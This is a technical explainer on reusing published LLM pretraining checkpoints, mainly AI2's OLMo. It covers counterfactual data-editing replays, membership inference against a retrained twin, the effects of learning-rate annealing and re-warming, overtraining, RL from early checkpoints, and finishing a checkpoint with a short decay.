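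For many purposes, a replay doesn't need to match the original run bit for bit. It can still produce an equally good model, though that model may answer individual questions differently. Groeneveld's team trained OLMo 7B twice, once on AMD chips and once on NVIDIA chips, using the same data order but slightly different batch sizes. After two trillion tokens, the two models performed almost identically on the team's tests.

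### Changing the text and training again

Branching means starting two or more continuations from one checkpoint. If the continuations differ by a single change, any consistent difference between the resulting models must come from that change. Researchers can then study cause and effect in pretraining without a second full run.

An early example is *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose OLMo because AI2 provided the intermediate checkpoints, optimizer state, learning-rate schedule and exact data order. They wrote 120 descriptions of invented facts that could not have been in the model's earlier training data, inserted them into some of the original batches, and otherwise kept the text and its order unchanged. In one condition the model trained on the same description ten times at intervals of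 100 steps, in another on paraphrases, and in a third on a description only once.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the finding by Chang's group that the model learned a little from each exposure and then gradually lost part of it. With only the finished weights, the group could have measured what the model knew at the end, but not these gains and losses during training.

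Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, turn this kind of experiment into a general recipe:

1. Choose a behaviour to explain, and find test questions on which it appears between two checkpoints. These might be facts that the model gets wrong at one checkpoint and right at the next.
2. Load the earlier checkpoint with its optimizer state, and reconstruct the batches that the original run used between the two.
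3. Search those batches for documents that might have caused the change.
4. Edit or replace these documents, and leave the rest of the text in its original order.
5. Train to the later checkpoint with the original learning-rate schedule.
6. Compare the new model with one trained on the unaltered text.

When Nadkarni's group repeated the same stretch of training from the same state and with the same data, the results varied. The group attributes this to "irreducible noise" from spreading the work across GPUs. Using the released next checkpoint as the model for the last step requires no extra training, but this noise could make it differ even from a model retrained on the same data. Nadkarni's group therefore also retrained on the original batches and ran every condition several times. LoopTitan's result suggests that suitable software can remove such noise, at least on one system.

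One of its case studies examines how OLMo 2 learns facts such as "The capital city of France is Paris". A common explanation is that the model learns the connection from documents that mention both names. To test this, the group selected facts that the 1B and 7B models had learned by a given checkpoint, and replaced every document in the preceding batches that contained both names. This affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The group then retrained the 1B model for 500 steps and the 7B model for 150, with five runs per condition.

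Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer would achieve. When the group replaced all documents that mentioned either name, the models no longer learned the facts at all, but this meant replacing far more documents, between 17% and 44% of them. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case. Documents that mention both names therefore help the model learn a fact, but it also learns from documents that mention only one, or from earlier batches.

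The recipe also worked on multiple-choice questions, where the group used search methods to find relevant documents. On selected questions from SciQ, a set of school science questions, the 1B model scored 89.8% after retraining on the original text and 48.3% when the group first replaced the documents that a keyword search ranked highest. The standard deviation between repeated runs was one or two points.

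These experiments also show why the released checkpoint makes a poor control. The group had selected questions that the released checkpoint answered correctly, so it scored 100% on them by construction. Models retrained on exactly the same text scored between 78% and 90%. If the group had compared results only with the released checkpoint, 10 to 22 points of ordinary variation would have looked like an effect of the missing documents.

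### Checking a result under the original conditions

Researchers can also use a saved training state to check whether a finding from continued pretraining holds in the original run. Lee's group studied how best to teach a model the content of 36 new documents (scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports). Most of the group's experiments used a new learning-rate schedule and smaller batches than the original pretraining, and either change might have affected the results.

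As a check, the group loaded OLMo 2 7B at step 925,000 with its optimizer state. It then trained for 100 steps with the original data stream, schedule and batch size of 1,024 sequences, adding the new material to each batch. This checkpoint comes about 3.9 trillion tokens into the run, and the continuation added roughly 420 million. All four continuations contained the same amount of text about the new documents:

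| Text added to the batches | Accuracy on stated facts | Accuracy on questions that need inference |
|---|---|---|
| None (the checkpoint before the continuation) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewritings in other genres | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewritings in other genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

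Another language model generated the rewritings, which were blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages. They helped here, as they had in the main experiments. Paraphrases were more useful with small batches but made little difference in this test, which fits Chang's finding that they didn't help at a batch size of 2,048. The batch size probably mattered more than the restored optimizer state, whose old averages fade within a few dozen steps at OLMo's settings.

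Other researchers have branched from OLMo checkpoints to compare training methods. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) starts from OLMo 2 1B after four trillion tokens and runs mid-training on 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with SAM, a method that steers the weights towards regions where small changes do little harm. Both runs used half the original chunk length and twice as many chunks per batch to fit the available GPUs. Because the chunks are different, the original shuffle no longer applies. The two new runs can still be compared with each other, but AI2's own run is a less exact control for either.

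### A whole stage with a twin

Banaei's group ran a much longer experiment than the continuations of a few hundred steps. They wanted to know how much trace a single document leaves in a model, which matters for copyright, privacy and leaked test questions. Investigators try to answer this with membership inference, judging from a model's output whether a text was in its training data. Researchers often test these methods by comparing old documents, which the model trained on, with documents published after the training data was collected. The two sets may differ in topic or style, so a method can appear to work when it is only detecting a document's age.

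The group avoided this problem with an experiment on AI2's recipe. It downloaded the OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from the end of the first stage, including the AdamW state, from the address in AI2's published configuration file. The software loaded the weights and optimizer state but set the update counter and data cursor to zero, because mid-training is a new stage with its own data. The group then reran mid-training on all 50 billion tokens in AI2's order, with some of the text replaced. OLMo 2 therefore has a public optimizer state and a public data order, although the documentation lists no optimizer state.

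The replacement text came from 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real papers, Wikipedia pages or posts from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the starting checkpoint to predict. One document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, went into the training data, and the other stayed out. Some documents went in several times, so there were 12,414 copies in all, which took up 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunk positions, or 0.197%. They made up only 0.135% of the tokens because many of the documents didn't fill their last chunk.

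AI2 had already trained the control. It had published a run of the same stage with the same seed, so that model had trained on the same text everywhere except in the replaced positions. Banaei's group calls it the twin. For each document d, the group calculated the gain

τ(d) = L_new(d) − L_twin(d)

where L is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct token. It then subtracted the gain of the document that stayed out from the gain of its partner that went in.

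The new run wasn't an exact replay. The group used 16 GPUs where AI2 had used 256, and the attention software and several other details differed. These differences could change the model's predictions, but coin flips decided which documents were included, so any effect should fall equally, on average, on the included and excluded documents. The experiment therefore didn't need bitwise exactness to be reliable.

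The pairs were also essential to control for the model's general improvement on papers from arXiv, a site for scientific preprints. ArXiv papers left out of the training data had an average gain of 0.042, more than the extra 0.023 from training on a particular paper. This general improvement probably occurred because 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv. In a simple comparison of the two models, much of it would have looked like evidence about individual papers.

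### One document and many

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and shared no long passage with the earlier training data. Training on a document had a small but clear effect. It raised the document's average log-probability by 0.0221 per token, which makes each correct token about 2.2% more likely, and the inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of the pairs.

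It is still too small to identify most individual documents. If an investigator sets the threshold to flag only 1% of documents that were not in the training data, the simplest measure that uses the twin for comparison flags 3.8% of those that were. A version that allows for the noise in each document's score flags 8.8%. If only 0.2% of the documents in a collection were in the training data, more than 99% of the documents the simple measure flags would be false alarms. Short StackExchange posts are the main exception. With a threshold set for that source alone, the simple measure flags 52% of the posts that were in the training data.

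Many documents together give much stronger evidence. With the twin, 13 matched pairs are enough for a standard statistical test to detect the training in 80% of attempts. The effect also grew almost in proportion to the number of copies of a document, up to 32. The share of arXiv papers detected rose from 6% with one copy to 79% with eight, though the figure for eight copies is based on only about 100 pairs.

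The intermediate checkpoints also revealed forgetting that could not be detected from the final model alone. At the end of the stage, documents from early in the run had left about as strong a trace as documents from late in the run, as though the model had forgotten nothing. The group then scored all the documents at 24 checkpoints of each run. Documents inserted before update 4,000 had an average peak effect of 0.084, but only 21% of it survived. Those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.022, because the learning rate was nearly zero by then, and kept 82%. Both sets ended with an effect of about 0.018 because later forgetting had nearly cancelled out the stronger early learning.

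Post-training did little to remove the traces. After the group put its model and the twin through AI2's full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

### A published checkpoint as a reference

An investigator outside an experiment like this won't have an exact twin, but may be able to use the checkpoint that the developer published from before the final stage. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so a high probability alone reveals little. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's log-probability from the finished model's cancels much of that difference in difficulty, and the remainder reflects what changed during the final stage.

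Banaei's group tested how well this works. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen document from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model used for comparison | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Matched pairs needed for 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best method tested) | 0.566 | 1.6% | Not reported |
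| Published checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Mid-training rerun with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The published checkpoint is a weak reference for a single document, but it can help with a collection of about a hundred. It works less well than the reruns because it lacks the whole mid-training stage, so the comparison reflects everything the model learned from 50 billion tokens as well as anything it learned from the documents in question.

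Another of AI2's published runs, trained with a different seed on the same data in a different order, was almost as good a reference as the exact twin. An outsider could produce a similar reference from the released checkpoint, but would need the same data mixture. Guessing an undisclosed mixture would probably give a weaker reference.

This limits the method where investigators need it most. AI2 publishes its training data, so anyone can search it directly for a document. Arcee AI published a pre-anneal checkpoint of Trinity Large without listing the data order, then trained on another seven trillion tokens. That checkpoint can also serve as a reference, but it is much further from the finished model than the one Banaei's group used, so the evidence would probably be even weaker.

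Testing whether a collection was in the training data also requires a fair comparison group, no matter how good the reference model is. When Banaei's group compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, all of them held out of training, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

### How far outsiders have gone

These studies show that researchers can resume a published run, change its data and get interpretable results with far less computation than a full pretraining run. They don't yet show that this works for large models. Banaei's group trained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, about 1.2% of the model's total training tokens. Nadkarni's and Lee's groups restored the training state of a 7B model but trained for only 150 and 100 steps respectively, or at most about 630 million tokens. Lee's group also trained models of up to 32B parameters,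 but with a new learning-rate schedule and without replaying the original run.

The evidence also depends heavily on one developer, AI2. Chang's, Nadkarni's, Lee's and Banaei's groups all used its OLMo models, and Nadkarni's co-author Noah Smith works there and helped build them. Repeating the earliest part of pretraining is feasible for a small model, since Nadkarni's group trained OLMo 2 1B from scratch for 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens. Banaei's group lacked the resources to repeat all four trillion tokens of the first stage, even at 1B parameters.

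## Why the learning rate at the saved moment matters

An outsider can rebuild a missing optimizer state within a few hundred training steps. Annealing the learning rate is harder to reverse because it changes the weights themselves. Two checkpoints of one model, saved at the same point in the same data, can behave quite differently in further training if one was saved while the learning rate was still high and the other after it had come down.

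### Two schedules

For years most developers used the cosine schedule. After the warm-up, the learning rate η follows half a cosine wave down from its peak:

η = η_min + ½ × (η_max − η_min) × (1 + cos(πx))

Here x is the share of the decay that the run has completed, from 0 to 1. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the usual settings are a warm-up of 0.1% to 0.5% of the steps, a minimum learning rate of one tenth of the peak, and a wave exactly as long as the planned run. The developer therefore has to choose the number of tokens in advance.

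The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) is simpler. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes it as keeping the rate constant for most of the run and lowering it only in the last 10% to 20% of the steps. The table compares the two schedules, ignoring the warm-up and assuming that the WSD run lowers its rate linearly to zero over the last fifth of the steps.

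| Point in the run | Cosine: share of peak rate | WSD: share of peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87% | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 100% |
| 75% | 23% | 100% |
| 90% | 12% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

Every checkpoint from the flat part of a WSD run is a pre-anneal checkpoint. The developer can continue training from it at the same learning rate, or branch off and anneal it into a finished model. A cosine run has no flat part, so its halfway checkpoint is already partly annealed, and only the last one is finished. Checkpoints from a cosine run therefore differ both in how much text they were trained on and in how far annealing has gone, which complicates several of the experiments below.

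Ibrahim's team tried a variant meant for models that will keep receiving new data. The learning rate first falls from its peak to a moderate constant level, stays there for as long as new data arrives, and drops quickly at the end. Later training resumes from the checkpoint at the end of the constant phase. A 405M model trained this way on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama reached about the same final loss as one trained with a cosine schedule. In a second test, the team trained the model on three separate 100-billion-token parts of SlimPajama in turn, and it forgot almost nothing at the boundaries. All the parts came from the same collection, though, so the test doesn't cover a change of language or subject.

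### Why loss falls during annealing

Tissue and co-authors compare the loss to the height of a ball on a playground slide with raised sides. Training moves the weights gradually down the slide, but because each step is fairly large, they also swing from side to side and spend most of their time somewhat above the slide's floor. Lowering the learning rate makes the swings smaller, so the weights settle towards the floor and the loss drops, even though they have hardly moved further down the slide.

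The drawback of a low learning rate is slow progress. Smaller steps move the weights less far down the loss surface, and the gradients shrink too. Tissue and colleagues therefore estimate that movement per step falls nearly in proportion to the square of the learning rate.

The loss also lags behind changes in the learning rate. In one experiment, the rate fell over 100 to 2,000 steps and then rose again. The loss kept falling for some time after the rate began to rise, and this delay was longer when the rate had fallen more steeply. A formula for the loss must therefore account for past changes in the rate.

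### A formula for the whole loss curve

Their formula gives the validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training, at any step s:

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. It stands for the total distance the weights have travelled. S₂ measures annealing. To compute it, start with r = 0 and update it at each step:

r = 0.999 × (previous r) + (previous learning rate − current learning rate)

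S₂ is the sum of all these values of r. While the rate is constant, r stays at zero and S₂ doesn't grow. When the rate falls, r becomes positive and S₂ rises. When the rate goes back up, r becomes negative and S₂ shrinks. The factor 0.999 makes the effect of each change fade over roughly a thousand steps. L₀, A, α and C are constants fitted to real runs.

For a model with 594 million parameters, not counting its embeddings, the fit was:

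L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S₂

The fit used two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant rate of 0.0002 and one with a cosine schedule. Each step covered about four million tokens. With the same constants, the formula predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs under other schedules with a mean error of about 0.2%, or roughly 0.006 in absolute loss. One of those schedules raised and lowered the rate several times, which neither of the fitted runs had done.

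### A worked example

For a run of 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0002, S₁ is 20,000 × 0.0002 = 4 and S₂ is zero. The predicted loss is 2.628 + 0.429 × 4^(−0.55), or 2.828.

If the rate falls linearly to zero over the last 4,000 steps, the first 16,000 steps contribute 3.2 to S₁ and the last 4,000, with an average rate of 0.0001, contribute 0.4. The rate drops by 0.00000005 per step, so r rises towards a thousand times that value, and summing r over the 4,000 steps gives S₂ = 0.151. The predicted loss is 2.628 + 0.212 − 0.062 = 2.778.

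| Annealing within 20,000 steps | S₁ | S₂ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0 | 2.828 |
| Last 1,000 steps | 3.9 | 0.074 | 2.801 |
| Last 4,000 steps | 3.6 | 0.151 | 2.778 |
| Last 10,000 steps | 3.0 | 0.180 | 2.788 |

Annealing over the last 4,000 steps of a 20,000-step run lowers the loss by 0.050, to 2.778. The formula predicts that training at a constant rate would take about 34,000 steps to reach the same loss, nearly 70% more training. An unannealed checkpoint therefore performs much worse than one from the same amount of training with a short final anneal. Annealing for half the run is worse than annealing for a fifth of it, because the lower learning rate slows the model's progress for too long.

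Suppose both checkpoints are now trained much further at the old rate. The unannealed one can continue as it is. The annealed one needs its rate raised again, which removes from S₂ everything the earlier fall added. After a few thousand steps its lead is gone, and its S₁ is 0.4 lower, equivalent to 2,000 fewer steps at full rate. This is a small disadvantage when training on more of the same text. If both runs continue for another 20,000 steps and anneal over the last 4,000, the formula predicts a loss of 2.707 for the checkpoint that started unannealed and 2.711 for the other.

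The formula is an empirical fit and fails in extreme cases. If the learning rate stays at zero after annealing, the weights can't change, yet S₂ keeps rising towards 0.2 and the predicted loss falls by another 0.02.

### When the text changes too

Outsiders usually want to train a model on something new. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, extend the formula to a run that switches from one collection of text to another:

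L = L₀ + A × (S₁ᵒˡᵈ + S₁ⁿᵉʷ)^(−α) − C₁ × S₂ᵒˡᵈ − C₂ × S₂ⁿᵉʷ + B × [1 − (1 + E × S₁ⁿᵉʷ)^(−β)]

"Old" and "new" mark the parts of S₁ and S₂ that built up before and after the switch. Annealing has two coefficients because its effect depends on the text the model is training on at the time. The last term is the distribution shift, with fitted constants B, E and β (this β is not an optimizer setting). It is zero at the switch, changes fast at first and then levels off at B. B is positive for loss on the old text, because the model forgets, and has to be negative for loss on the new text, because the model learns.

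The shift depends on S₁ⁿᵉʷ, the distance travelled since the switch, so a low learning rate slows both the forgetting and the learning. Wang's team tested whether the shift also depends on the checkpoint by switching to the new text at several points of a constant-rate run. The shift curves nearly overlapped, and they stayed the same for models of different sizes. As long as the rate is constant, early and late checkpoints therefore shift towards new text at the same pace, and any advantage of one over the other comes from the remaining terms.

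### Loss potential

Wang's team uses the term "loss potential" for a model's capacity to improve further through annealing, and defines it as the learning rate at the end of pretraining divided by the peak rate. It is 0.1 for a finished Pythia model and 1 for Arcee AI's TrueBase, which was saved before any annealing.

The experiments used models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters, again without embeddings. The models trained first on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and then on Knowledge-Pile, which is closer to FineWeb than the legal texts that the team also tried. In one test, each model started on Knowledge-Pile at the learning rate where its pretraining had ended, and the rate then fell to zero. Models with higher loss potential reached lower loss on Knowledge-Pile. This result is almost inevitable, because a fully annealed model starts the test at a learning rate of zero and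 can't learn anything.

The test with re-warming is more informative. The learning rate rose from zero to a fixed level, such as a tenth of the pretraining peak, and then fell back to zero. The less annealed models still reached lower loss on the new text every time.

In the formula, a fall in the rate from 0.0002 to zero eventually adds 0.2 to S₂, however the developer spreads it out. If the developer anneals before publishing, an outsider who re-warms to the old peak and anneals again gains nothing in S₂ⁿᵉʷ, because the rise and the fall cancel. That model keeps a benefit of C₁ × 0.2. If the developer publishes the unannealed checkpoint, the whole fall happens on the new text and the benefit is C₂ × 0.2. According to Wang and colleagues, C₂ is often larger than C₁ for loss on new text. The difference, (C₂ − C₁) × 0.2, remains however long the continuation lasts.

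Wang's team therefore advises developers of open models to also release a version with high loss potential. Some developers already use such checkpoints themselves. According to Ibrahim's paper, DeepSeek started from a checkpoint without learning rate decay when it trained DeepSeek-V2 on another six trillion tokens to improve its coding.

The advice is based on losses in fairly small models, not on task performance, and it concerns only the new text. The opposite could be true for the old text, if annealing on the old text lowers the loss there more than annealing on the new text does. The formula also implies a limit on how closely a model can return to its old loss after the switch.

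### Should a finished model's rate go back up?

Most published models are finished, so most outsiders have to decide whether to re-warm. Two careful studies give opposite advice.

Ibrahim's team started from a 405M model that had completed a cosine schedule on the Pile, with its learning rate falling from 0.0003 to 0.00003. They tested five schedules for continuing the training, on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama and separately on 200 billion tokens of German web text. One schedule kept the rate at 0.00003, and another raised it back to 0.0003 and kept it there. The other three raised it to half the old peak, the old peak or twice the old peak, then lowered it along a new cosine. Models trained on these three schedules learned the new text clearly better than those trained at either constant rate, in both English and German. A higher peak led to slightly more learning and more forgetting.

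Re-warming the learning rate harmed what the model had already learned, even when the training text stayed the same. When Ibrahim's team raised the rate back to its old peak and trained the model on the Pile again, loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1, compared with 0.35 when the new text was SlimPajama. With twice the old peak, the rises were 0.2 and 0.45. The models recovered slowly, even when trained on the Pile again.

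The first formula predicts rises of about this size. Raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.0003 lowers S₂ by 0.27, which adds 0.411 × 0.27, or 0.11, to the loss. Raising it to twice the old peak adds 0.23. The constants come from another model trained on other data, so the close match may be partly luck, but it is consistent with the idea that re-warming mostly undoes the earlier annealing.

*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) advises against any warm-up. The NVIDIA team took a 15-billion-parameter model pretrained on eight trillion tokens, also with a cosine schedule, and trained it on another 300 billion. The best schedule started at pretraining's final learning rate, 0.000045, and lowered it to a hundredth of that. With this schedule, the model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 55.7%. Three schedules with a warm-up reached between 54.8% and 55.1%.

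These differences are small, and most of them come from one benchmark. On MGSM, which tests school mathematics in several languages, the model scored 45.2% without a warm-up and between 41.5% and 42.5% with one. On the coding test HumanEval, all three warm-up schedules did as well as no warm-up or better. Each schedule has only one score, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is chance.

The studies also never tested the same thing:

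| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Parmar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 405M | 15B |
| Pretraining | 300B tokens | 8T tokens |
| Tokens per parameter | About 740 | About 530 |
| Continuation | 300B or 200B tokens | 300B tokens |
| Continuation as share of pretraining | 100% or 67% | 3.75% |
| New text | Another English collection, or German | Mostly the same sources, plus questions and answers |
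| Peak rates tried, as share of old peak | 50%, 100% and 200% | About 10% to 15% |
| Alternative without re-warming | Constant at 10% of old peak | Decay from 10% to 0.1% of old peak |
| Measure | Loss on old and new text | Average of four benchmarks |

Parmar and colleagues never used a learning rate above 15% of the old peak, so their result is weak evidence about returning to the full rate. Ibrahim's team didn't test the schedule that performed best at NVIDIA. The team's low-rate run stayed at 0.00003 throughout, without a final decay.

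The length of the continuation explains much of the remaining disagreement. In Ibrahim's SlimPajama experiment, re-warming to the old peak roughly doubled S₁, the total distance the weights had travelled, while staying at the low rate added only about 18%. Since a model needs distance to learn new text, the low rate limited its learning. For the NVIDIA model, even a full return to the old peak would have added less than 4% to S₁. The text was also mostly familiar, and the only new source was 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers. Nearly all the remaining gain came from selecting better data and finishing the annealing, and a warm-up only delayed the annealing.

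Both results can therefore be true. Re-warming makes sense for a large amount of new text, while a short top-up on familiar text does better with a plain decay. Neither study covers the case in between, such as teaching a large, heavily trained model a new language with a trillion tokens.

Someone who starts from a pre-anneal checkpoint doesn't face this choice, because the rate is still high and only has to fall once. But the type of schedule may still matter. The NVIDIA team also continued its model with a WSD schedule, and the model reached only 52.8%. The team suspects that a continuation should keep the type of decay used in pretraining. If so, an outsider who resumes a cosine run partway through should follow the rest of the cosine. The team also found, as Ibrahim's had with a much smaller model, that a fresh optimizer state made a negligible difference.

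### Does long pretraining make a model fragile?

Annealing may not be the only reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that too much pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the published intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Amber on conversations, or on images with text, and chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

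Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving as it was trained on more text. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful assistants, the checkpoint with three trillion tokens did worse than the one with 2.3 trillion, by about 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance dropped to the level of models trained on half as much text. With images, longer pretraining kept improving performance on the new task, but later checkpoints lost more of their earlier knowledge.

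The OLMo 7B models showed no such decline up to three trillion tokens, possibly because they were trained on fewer tokens per parameter. In the 1B model, the decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, and a 7B model would need more than 17 trillion to reach that ratio. Few models have been trained on so many tokens for their size, but the 8B version of Apertus 1.5 comes close, with 19 trillion.

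Springer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their OLMo comparison. All the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had been trained on more text and also annealed further. The 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint had the higher loss potential, and Wang's results suggest that this alone would make it adapt better.

To separate the two causes, the team trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, each with its own cosine schedule down to zero. It then either added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models on six tasks, including mathematics, code and movie reviews. Noise of the same strength and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate both did more harm the longer a model had pretrained. Beyond a certain point, this harm outweighed the benefit of extra pretraining, so models pretrained for longer ended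 up worse after the noise or fine-tuning.

Tuning the learning rate for each model removed only part of the problem. Longer pretraining eventually worsened the loss on general text in four of the six tasks, and worsened performance on the task itself in two. So the number of tokens has an effect of its own, at least in tiny models. It remains unclear how much of the OLMo-1B result comes from the number of tokens and how much from annealing.

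The paper offers an explanation based on a simple network of two linear layers. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise can disturb each learned feature, which adds at least 2dγ² × σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the strength of the noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one raises the loss overall. Real language models are far more complicated, but the same trade-off would explain why small models, with little room for further improvement, show the decline first.

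When fine-tuning a small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, it is worth trying a few earlier checkpoints as well as the last one, if the developer has published them. The risk of a decline also depends on how much the later training changes the weights. A lower learning rate can delay the decline, but the model usually learns somewhat less.

### Reinforcement learning from early checkpoints

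Developers can adapt a checkpoint with reinforcement learning as well as by fine-tuning it on examples. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) examines how early a model can benefit from reinforcement learning. In this study, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and software rewards those that end in the correct result. Developers normally apply reinforcement learning last, after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

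One study trained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. At the four-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised the share of GSM8K school math problems solved on the first try from about 2% to about 18%. From ten billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone, without any training on worked solutions, did about as well on the first try as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning when the fine-tuning data had one solution per problem. With about 23 solutions per problem, the usual sequence did better.

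The earliest results are less reliable than these figures suggest, because between four and ten billion tokens some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked. On the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, reinforcement learning fell behind supervised fine-tuning. Adding ten billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining closed that gap. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but hardly increased the gain from reinforcement learning.

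Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning barely changed them. Reinforcement learning also raised the share of GSM8K problems for which at least one of 32 answers was correct, but slightly lowered that share when applied after supervised fine-tuning. When Bansal's team averaged the updates from both methods at every step, the model did best on this measure but did worse on the first try than with either method alone.

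These results don't contradict Springer's, because even at the end of pretraining, Bansal's model had been trained on only about 50 tokens per parameter, far below the level at which OLMo-1B's performance began to degrade. But the results have the same weakness as the OLMo comparison. On the cosine schedule, the learning rate at four billion tokens was still about 98% of its peak, while the last checkpoint was fully annealed. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can work on a nearly unannealed checkpoint, but it can't show whether later checkpoints respond better because they were trained on more tokens or because they were annealed further.

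An outsider can at least test a candidate checkpoint before running the full training. In Bansal's tests, the checkpoints that most often got at least one correct answer in several attempts also tended to score highest after reinforcement learning. Generating a few dozen answers per problem takes little compute and can rule out checkpoints that are still too early.

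## Finishing a published checkpoint with a short final stage

An intermediate checkpoint usually scores lower than the finished model because its developer has not yet lowered the learning rate to zero or trained it on the best text. An outsider can do both in one short run, following the same steps as a developer's mid-training. They pick a late checkpoint, prepare a mixture of high-quality text, and train on it while the learning rate falls to zero. If they have enough compute, they repeat the run with the text in a different order and average the final weights.

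### Choosing the checkpoint

A checkpoint's loss before annealing is a poor guide to which checkpoint will make the best finished model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) compares 7B models that AI2 trained on 300 billion tokens at four peak learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.0012. At that point, models trained at higher rates had worse loss. AI2 then annealed each model over another 50 billion tokens, and the differences almost disappeared. Someone who compared only the losses before annealing might have rejected a good checkpoint because its learning rate was still high.

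The amount of earlier training matters much more, and the one-time improvement from annealing can't make up for trillions of missing tokens. After annealing, the 300-billion-token models averaged between 62.5% and 64.1% on nine multiple-choice tests. Models that AI2 annealed after two trillion tokens averaged about 74%, although their anneal was also twice as long and used better text.

### The shape and length of the decay

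Let η₀ be the learning rate at the checkpoint, D the number of steps in the decay, and s the number of steps completed so far. A linear decay sets the rate to

η = η₀ × (1 − s/D)

and a 1 − square-root decay sets it to

η = η₀ × (1 − √(s/D))

Both end at zero, but the square-root version falls faster at first and then levels out:

| Share of the decay completed | Linear | 1 − square root |
|---|---|---|
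| 25% | 75% of η₀ | 50% of η₀ |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 75% | 25% | 13% |

The learning rate averages half of η₀ over a linear decay and a third of η₀ over a square-root decay, so the square-root version moves the weights less far but gives them more time to settle. The difference in loss is probably small. For the earlier example of a 20,000-step run that anneals over its last 4,000 steps, the loss formula by Tissue and co-authors gives 2.775 with the square-root decay and 2.778 with the linear one, a gap smaller than the formula's usual error.

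The length of the final stage varies far more between developers. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 405B had a final anneal of only 40 million tokens after about 15 trillion tokens of earlier training. MiniCPM's took 20 billion tokens after one trillion, and Nemotron-4's took one trillion after eight trillion.

A checkpoint with a higher learning rate generally needs a longer decay. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, tested this with a 0.6B model. At the lowest peak rate they tried, decaying over 40% of the run came within 0.01 of the best loss, while the highest peak rate needed 80%. They then trained a 2B model on 439 billion tokens and continued from that checkpoint with decays of five different lengths:

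| Tokens in the decay | Average score on 15 tests |
|---|---|
| 60B | 52.0% |
| 120B | 53.2% |
| 240B | 54.0% |
| 480B | 55.5% |
| 960B | 56.0% |

The longer decays also gave the model more text, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. It does show that an outsider who finishes an early checkpoint with little training gives up the four points that sixteen times as much training added.

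### The worked case of OLMo 2

AI2 planned the cosine schedule of OLMo 2 7B for five trillion tokens but stopped it after 3.90 trillion. By the cosine formula, the learning rate had fallen to about 0.00006 by that point, a fifth of its peak. AI2 then lowered it linearly from there to zero over 50 billion tokens, or about 11,900 steps. The final model is the average of three such anneals.

One anneal used 1.3% as many tokens as pretraining, and all three together used 3.8%. One anneal took about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and all three about 6.3 × 10²¹, compared with 1.6 × 10²³ for pretraining.

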